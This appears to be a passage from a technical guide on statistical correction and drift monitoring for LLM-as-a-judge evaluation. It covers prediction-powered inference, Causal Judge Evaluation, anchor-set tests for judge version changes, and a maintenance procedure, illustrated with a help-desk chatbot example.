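Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula for the error when a correction comes from another model's answers:

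$$\text{error} = \frac{\theta\,(\text{sens}_{\text{own}}-\text{sens}_{\text{used}})-(1-\theta)(\text{spec}_{\text{own}}-\text{spec}_{\text{used}})}{\text{sens}_{\text{used}}+\text{spec}_{\text{used}}-1}$$

Here θ is the model's true rate, "own" refers to the judge's error rates on that model's answers, and "used" refers to the error rates used in the correction. For the related chatbot, the formula gives (0.47 × 0.1) / 0.7, or the same seven points. A less accurate judge makes the denominator smaller and the error larger.

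A shared correction can also unfairly lower the score of a model from the judge's own family. Fiedler had Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judge answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice knowledge test. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. Their decisions were checked against the answer key. The shared correction used error rates measured only on Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were the company's current model and Gemma 3 a new one. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

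| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw verdicts | Shared correction | Separate corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | 0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 |

The shared correction was worse than no correction in all four cases, with a 95% interval entirely below zero each time. In biology, the Gemma judge passed only 75% of Gemma 3's correct solutions, compared with 98% of Qwen's, so a correction based on Qwen's answers put Gemma 3 much too low. Family probably isn't the reason, since Mistral Large showed almost the same difference.

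Separate corrections removed most of this error, but in biology they were too imprecise to use. With Mistral Large, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. The denominator of the correction for Gemma 3 was 0.09, which means the judge could barely distinguish Gemma 3's good reasoning from its bad reasoning.

Fiedler recommends reporting a judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one for each model, and treating a clear difference between models as a reason not to share a correction. Sharing isn't necessarily safe when there is no clear difference. In maths, neither judge's figures differed clearly between the two models, but the shared correction produced a false lead for Qwen.

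### Prediction-powered inference

Few human ratings give a noisy average, and many judge scores give a biased one, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the problem. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. The judge scores every answer, people rate a random sample of them, and the estimate is

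$$\text{average of all judge scores} + \text{average of (human} - \text{judge) in the sample}$$

Suppose the judge gives chatbot A's 1,000 answers an average of 8.4. People rate 100 of them and give an average of 7.2, while the judge's average for the same 100 is 8.5. The judge scores these answers 1.3 points higher than people do, so the estimated human average for all 1,000 is 8.4 − 1.3 = 7.1. This is slightly below 7.2 because, going by the judge's scores, the 100 answers were a little better than the rest.

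Prediction-powered inference works for scores as well as yes-or-no verdicts, and it doesn't assume that the judge is unbiased. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which applies the method to search results, explains that the human ratings measure the judge's systematic error and that each further judged answer makes the estimate more precise without adding bias.

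The judge helps more when its scores correlate more strongly with the human ratings. A refined version, PPI++, sets the judge's weight and falls back on the human average when the judge is poor. If there are many more judged answers than rated ones, its margin is close to the one given earlier for linear regression, which was 0.33 points with 100 ratings and a correlation of 0.5. The ratings alone would give a margin of 0.38, so with the judge, 100 ratings are as precise as about 133 without it. With a correlation of 0.8, they would be as precise as about 278.

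*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* turns this into a rule of thumb. A judge is worth including if its squared correlation with human scores is at least 0.4, and is too poor to use below 0.2. The help desk's judge, at 0.25, falls in between. The paper's software does not report any result based on fewer than 15 human labels.

The same paper reports simulations of significance tests on raw judge scores. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when the judge's agreement with people was "almost perfect". The help-desk figures show how this can happen. If two chatbots are equally good and one gets a family bonus of 0.2 points, a test on 1,000 answers from each would find a difference about seven times its standard error. The scores do differ, but the difference comes from the judge. A more consistent judge would make the bonus look even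 more significant.

If people rate a sample from each chatbot, prediction-powered inference removes such a bonus from the average, because the measured difference between judge and human scores includes the bonus. Unlike matching every chatbot to the same human distribution, this keeps the real differences between chatbots. But it needs enough human ratings: with 100 per chatbot, the margin of 0.33 is larger than the bonus.

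Using separate samples for the two models also helped in Fiedler's experiment. For maths, PPI++ estimated Gemma 3's lead at −0.9 and −0.8 points with the two judges, close to the true 0.3, using no more labels in total than the shared correction. For biology, it ranked the correct model first but estimated the lead at 14.9 and 13.7 points instead of 4.8.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

Causal Judge Evaluation, the method of Landesberg and Narayan, starts from the same design. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a small sample has reference ratings. The difference is that it first converts the judge's scores with a fitted map g, the isotonic regression described earlier, and then corrects what the map gets wrong:

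$$\text{average of } g(j) \text{ for all answers} + \text{average of } \big(h-g(j)\big) \text{ in the sample}$$

For the second average, the prediction for each rated answer comes from a map fitted without that answer. Otherwise the map would look more accurate than it is on new answers.

Their results show why correction matters more for combined scores than for rankings. Raw judge scores put 90.9% of pairs of models in the right order, and the full method, with answer length included, raised this only to 94.4%. But the typical error in a model's average fell from 0.083 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a 100-point scale, the raw error is more than eight points, about as large as the accuracy gaps between the help-desk chatbots. The 95% intervals around the raw averages contained the true average in none of the 50 runs, while the intervals around the corrected averages contained it about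 95% of the time.

The method can also save money. With 5,000 prompts and GPT-5 standing in for human raters, it ordered 99% of pairs correctly using ratings for 5% of the prompts, at a fourteenth of the cost of rating them all. This was its best result, and the saving depends on GPT-5 costing about 16 times as much as the judge.

Landesberg and Narayan compared their method with the yes-or-no correction on 9,999 pairs of answers with human votes, using the same judge and the same number of labels. Their method had a typical error of 0.4 percentage points and a margin of 1.5 points. The yes-or-no correction, at its best setting, had a typical error of 6.1 points and a margin of 13.6. Turning the judge's score into a yes or no discards how strongly the judge preferred an answer, and dividing by a small denominator then magnifies the noise.

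The yes-or-no correction was better when the labelled sample was unrepresentative. In the full data, the first answer won about 51% of the time. When the researchers chose a labelled sample in which it won 30% of the time, their own estimate was 14 points too low, while the yes-or-no correction stayed within a point of the truth on average. Lee and colleagues show in simulations that prediction-powered inference has a similar weakness. The yes-or-no correction therefore suits a company that can't weight its ratings to match its normal traffic.

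Causal Judge Evaluation also gives no average when the ratings don't cover the judge's range of scores. In the earlier isotonic example, the lowest judge score in the anchor set was 7, which the map turned into 4.5. If the judge gives some of a new chatbot's answers a 5, the map turns those scores into 4.5 as well, because people rated no answers with a judge score below 7. Landesberg and Narayan treat more than 5% of a model's scores falling outside the rated range as a warning sign. Their method then reports only a ranking and the limits within which the average could lie, until people have rated some answers with scores outside that range.

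A ranking doesn't help when a combined score needs an average, but the limits do. Suppose the judge gives 20% of the new chatbot's answers a 5. People might rate these answers anywhere from 1 to 4.5, so the chatbot's average could be up to 0.7 points lower than the map's estimate, and its combined score up to 3.5 points lower on the 100-point scale. If a drop of that size could change the order, the company should have people rate some of those answers before it ranks the chatbot.

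### The margin of a combined score

An interval for the judge's part is only half of what the company needs, because accuracy has a margin too. If the two errors are independent and the metrics have equal weight, the margin of the combined score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{(\text{judge margin})^2+(\text{accuracy margin})^2}$$

With 100 human ratings per chatbot, the judge margin is about 3.3 points on the 100-point scale. With 500 factual questions, the accuracy margin is about 4 points. The margin is then about 2.7 points on each combined score and nearly 4 on the difference between two chatbots. C's 2-point lead over B on the human scale could therefore be chance, although asking both chatbots the same questions would usually narrow the margin somewhat. More factual questions alone wouldn't rule out chance, because even if the accuracies were known exactly, the human ratings would leave a margin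 of about 2.3 points on the difference.

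## Detecting a change in the judge

A few months after launch, the judge's average score for the help-desk company's chatbot falls from 8.4 to 7.9. The chatbot may have become worse, for example after an update. The judge may have changed, because its provider released a new version or someone edited its prompt. Or customers may have started asking about something new, such as furniture, and the judge, though unchanged, no longer scores the answers as people would.

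The company can tell these causes apart by having the judge re-score old answers that people have already rated and by asking people to rate some new answers.

| What changed | Judge's scores for the old answers | Gap between judge and people on new answers |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | Same | Same |
| The judge | Different | Usually different |
| The material | Same | Different |

Judge drift is a change over time in how a judge's scores relate to human ratings, so it covers the last two rows. Scores can also fall because customers ask harder questions, even if neither the chatbot nor the judge has changed. Rerunning the chatbot on a fixed set of questions would show whether that is the reason.

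### What a new version can do

New versions of a judge can shift scores a lot in either direction. In the essay study, Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the Brazilian essays 45 points out of 1,000 higher than Sonnet 4 did, and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite did. Agreement with the human marks also clearly changed in four of the five pairs.

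A newer judge isn't always more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) makes 18 comparisons between neighbouring models in two families. Only two showed a clear gain in accuracy, both for the step from the 1.7-billion to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3. None of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed a clear gain.

Comparing only average scores can miss the most serious changes in a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three judges on the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was only slightly stricter than Gemma 3 on average, but it was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, and replacing version 3.1 with it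 changed 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone who read only the comments might have missed the problem. Mistral Small 3.2 could still tell good work from bad on 48 pieces of code.

### The anchor-set test

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell a changed judge from a worse chatbot. Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside a fixed set of answers with human ratings, called the anchor set. The judge scores all the anchors once, which gives a baseline for the gap between its scores and people's. The current judge then re-scores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals. The anchors are old answers, so updating the chatbot can't affect these scores. Apart from random variation, only a change in the judge can shift their average.

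Suppose the company divides its scores by 10, so the live average has fallen by 0.05, from 0.84 to 0.79. People gave the anchors an average of 0.60, and the judge originally gave them 0.72, a gap of 0.12.

| Judge's new average for the anchors | New gap | Likely explanation for the fall of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.07 | The judge has become 0.05 harsher, which explains the whole fall |
| 0.72 | 0.12 | The judge hasn't changed, so the cause is the chatbot or the material |
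| 0.70 | 0.10 | The judge explains about 0.02, and 0.03 remains |

This reasoning assumes that a change affects the anchors and the live answers equally. The company also has to allow for noise. In Sunkavalli's data, the change in a single essay's score between versions had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points out of 1,000. With 20 anchors, the company could therefore estimate the average shift to within about 21 to 46 points, and with 100 anchors, to within about 9 to 20.

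A single comparison is enough for a planned change of judge. The company has both versions score the same anchors and runs an ordinary significance test on the differences. With 20 essays, this test had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of Sunkavalli's five shifts. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, took about 100 essays. Tracking the judge's agreement with human marks was less sensitive. With 20 essays, it had a 77% chance of detecting even the 133-point shift.

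### A test that allows constant checking

Unannounced changes are harder to catch because the company has to keep testing for them. An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the company ran 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%.

Li's test avoids this by treating each re-scored anchor as a bet. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the judge has become harsher. If G₀ is the baseline gap and G is the gap on the anchor just scored, the stake changes according to

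$$\text{new stake} = \text{old stake}\times\left(1+\lambda\,\frac{G_0-G}{2}\right)$$

Here λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier results. Suppose λ is 1 and the judge scores the next anchor 0.08 below its human rating. The gap has gone from 0.12 to −0.08, so the stake grows by 10%. If the judge instead scores that anchor 0.32 above its human rating, the stake shrinks by 10%.

If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the stake stays the same on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the stake *ever* reaching 100 is then at most 1%, however often the company looks. If the judge has become harsher, the bets tend to win and the gains compound. If the stake grew by a steady 5% per anchor, it would pass 100 after 95 anchors.

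The test also needs a bet that the judge has become more lenient, and each quality needs its own pair of bets. Five qualities require ten bets, so an alarm threshold of 100 for each bet keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 10%.

Another set of bets tests whether the live answers have got worse. A cheap judge scores every answer, and the main judge scores a sample to correct the cheap judge's errors. This live alarm tests each topic and quality separately and tolerates a fall of up to 0.05, so the fall in the example would have to be slightly larger to set it off.

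A harsher judge also lowers the live scores, and the live alarm may go off before the anchor alarm does. The rule for naming the cause therefore includes a waiting period, such as 300 answers:

- If neither alarm goes off, the verdict is that nothing has changed.
- If the anchor alarm goes off before the live alarm, without it, or during the waiting period after it, the verdict is "judge".
- If the live alarm goes off and the waiting period passes without an anchor alarm, the verdict is "system", meaning the chatbot.

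When both the judge and the chatbot have changed, the verdict is still "judge", because a changed judge makes the live scores unreliable. The company has to recalibrate the judge before it can tell whether the chatbot has become worse.

### Results and cost

Li tested the method on human-rated chatbot answers and on summaries of Reddit posts. Each run had 1,200 items, and the judge changed after the first 300. The anchor set had 200 items, and the judge re-scored one anchor item for every five live items. For the new version, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. For the stricter prompt, Li told Gemini 3.1 Pro to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt.

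| What changed | Correct verdicts, chatbot answers | Correct verdicts, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, waiting period of 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, waiting period of 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Worse system, same judge | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

The new version of the judge was more lenient by at most about 0.07 on any quality, and detecting the change took a median of about 500 chatbot answers. With only 50 anchors, re-scored once every 20 answers, the test detected the change in 4 of 60 runs. It never wrongly attributed the change to the system, partly because the live alarm reacts only to falling scores.

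The stricter prompt is a better test of whether the method can identify the cause, because it lowered most scores and could set off the live alarm. In half of the 120 runs, the system also got worse. The longer wait reduced wrong verdicts on chatbot answers from 29 to 10. The prompt lowered scores more for summaries than for chatbot answers, so the anchor alarm went off sooner for summaries and the method made fewer mistakes. All these runs used the same two changes of judge, so 60 successes out of 60 don't show that the test would catch 60 different new versions.

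Li also ran a rolling z-test on the same anchor scores. This common method repeatedly compares the average of recent scores with the baseline. When nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot-answer runs and 67% of the summary runs. A more careful classical test, with a threshold set on separate data, kept false alarms to 8% on chatbot answers but caught the new version in only 8% of runs.

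The method costs about 64% as much as having the main judge score every live answer. The cheap judge accounts for 12.5 percentage points of this, the main judge's sample of live answers for 30, and the anchors for 20. With the waiting period of 300, the cost on chatbot answers was 68% to 71%. A version costing 21% missed most declines in the system. These figures exclude the cost of paying people to rate the anchors.

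### Changes that the anchors miss

Anchors reveal little about how the judge scores material unlike them. Suppose a new version of the judge scores answers to furniture questions 0.2 lower and everything else the same. If 5% of the anchors are about furniture, the average score across all anchors falls by only 0.01. Li's test pools all topics because splitting the anchors by topic would leave few in each group and require a higher alarm threshold.

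The anchors also need to cover the full range of quality. Zhang and Yang used 48 anchors and chose half of them for being clearly sound or clearly flawed. Gemma 4 looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the anchors but only 0.11 stricter on the wider set of proposals. Anchors can also understate a difference. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors and 0.73 stricter on the wider set.

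Li's test tracks only the average gap, so it can miss a change in how the judge ranks the anchors. If a new version gave every anchor the old version's average score, the average gap would stay the same even though the judge could no longer tell the anchors apart. The company should also check the rank correlation and the number of ties.

Finally, the human ratings can go out of date. If the company starts offering free returns, an old answer that quotes a return fee is no longer helpful. A judge with the new policy in its prompt would correctly score that answer lower, but this might set off the anchor alarm. People need to re-rate or replace such anchors.

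### New material and an unchanged judge

In *PromptOps* (2026), Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues study judges whose agreement with people changes because the cases change. They used human ratings, from 1 to 5, of bias, toxicity and personalisation in conversations between customers and online shops' chatbots. Each test stream had 500 turns, and the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. The judges were GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4. Software revised the judge's prompt up to six times, using the human scores for the turns so far.

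The table shows one method, which rewrites only the scoring criteria, with GPT-5.4 nano on streams that began with low-scoring turns.

| Part of the stream | Median error | Compared with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the change | 0.37 | 58% lower |
| Just after the change | 0.66 | 12% higher |
| After the next revision | 0.69 | 11% lower |
| After the last revision | 0.52 | 25% lower |

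The revised prompt had become too specialised in the earlier cases. These figures imply that the original prompt's error fell at the change, from roughly 0.9 to 0.6. For these streams, the experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a tuned prompt can go out of date than that an untouched one does. Every method that Kleinkop and colleagues tested on changing streams, with both judges, lost some of its advantage over the original prompt after the change and usually regained only part of it.

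Revising the prompt as soon as errors rose worked better than revising it on a fixed schedule. Revising whenever the average error over the last 20 turns reached 0.4 gave an error of 0.47 over the whole stream, compared with 0.53 on the schedule. A slower trigger, with a window of 50 turns and a threshold of 0.6, did worse than the schedule, with an error of 0.56. But the software immediately received a human score for every turn, which a real help desk wouldn't have.

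Netflix uses a more realistic amount of human rating. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that checks short texts explaining why a viewer might like a title. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 new explanations, with extra weight on recently added titles. The majority verdict is the standard for both the judge and the individual raters. The judge passes if its agreement with that standard is no more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. For example, if three raters agree with the majority 90%, 94% and 98% of the time, the judge needs at least 86%.

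Kong and colleagues apply the same rule separately to new titles, where they expect a mismatch to appear first. The judge passed every check during a five-week trial, so the trial didn't test what happens after a failure. The limit also falls when the raters disagree more, which is fair in a difficult week but could let a worse judge pass. The people reading the explanations found problems that didn't show up in the agreement figures, such as comparisons between stand-up specials with similar labels but very different cultural settings.

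The help desk could do something similar on a smaller scale. Landesberg and Narayan recommend repeating their test of the map, described earlier, with fresh ratings for each new period. If the map fails the test but the anchors' scores haven't changed, new material is a likely cause.

### Trained judges and newer models

Some companies train a small model specially for judging instead of prompting a general one. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges can assess answers from newer models. They trained each of three models in three ways, using pairs of answers to difficult mathematics problems. Each pair contained one right and one wrong answer from the same model. The training answers came from older, weaker models such as Gemma 2 9B, and the test answers came from newer, stronger ones such as Gemma 3 12B.

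All nine judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. This may be partly because stronger models make subtler mistakes. A fairer comparison tests judges trained on old answers and judges trained on new ones on the same newer answers. Training on new answers improved accuracy in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. It made less difference on the older models' answers, changing accuracy by −3.3 to +2.1 points.

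In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges were also less accurate on questions that hadn't appeared in their training, by up to 10.2 points. The questions had definite answers, so the figures may not apply to judging helpfulness or tone. Even so, a company with a trained judge should test it again whenever it starts judging a new generation of chatbots.

### A maintenance procedure

1. Record the judge's exact version, prompt, scale and settings with every score, and keep the answers themselves. The company should request a dated version where the provider offers one, because a general model name may later point to a different version. It can't rely on the old version staying available, though. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the essay study.

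2. Re-run the anchors on a schedule and before every planned change. Zhang and Yang suggest a check of about 200 judge calls. It first looks for a loss of detail, such as more than half the scores being identical, then for changes in the ranking, and only then for a shift in the average. The old judge should score the anchors twice, because some of the ranking will change even without a new version.

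3. Refit the map if the ordering has held up. The human ratings of the anchors can stay the same, so only the new judge's scores are needed. In Sunkavalli's essay data, the switch from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have looked like a 133-point decline in students' writing. Fitting a separate correction for each version on 100 essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average, though a single correction could be off by about 13 points either way. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the company should keep the old one or try another prompt.

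4. Re-score old outputs with the new judge before comparing results across the change. A new map can't restore an ordering that has changed. After the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the two versions disagreed about which side of a cutoff a proposal belonged on in 33% of cases, and in 19% even after Zhang and Yang had corrected the scale. Suppose last year's chatbot scored 8.2 with the old judge and this year's scores 7.9 with the new one. If the new judge gives last year's answers to the same questions 7.6, the new chatbot is 0.3 points ahead, not behind.
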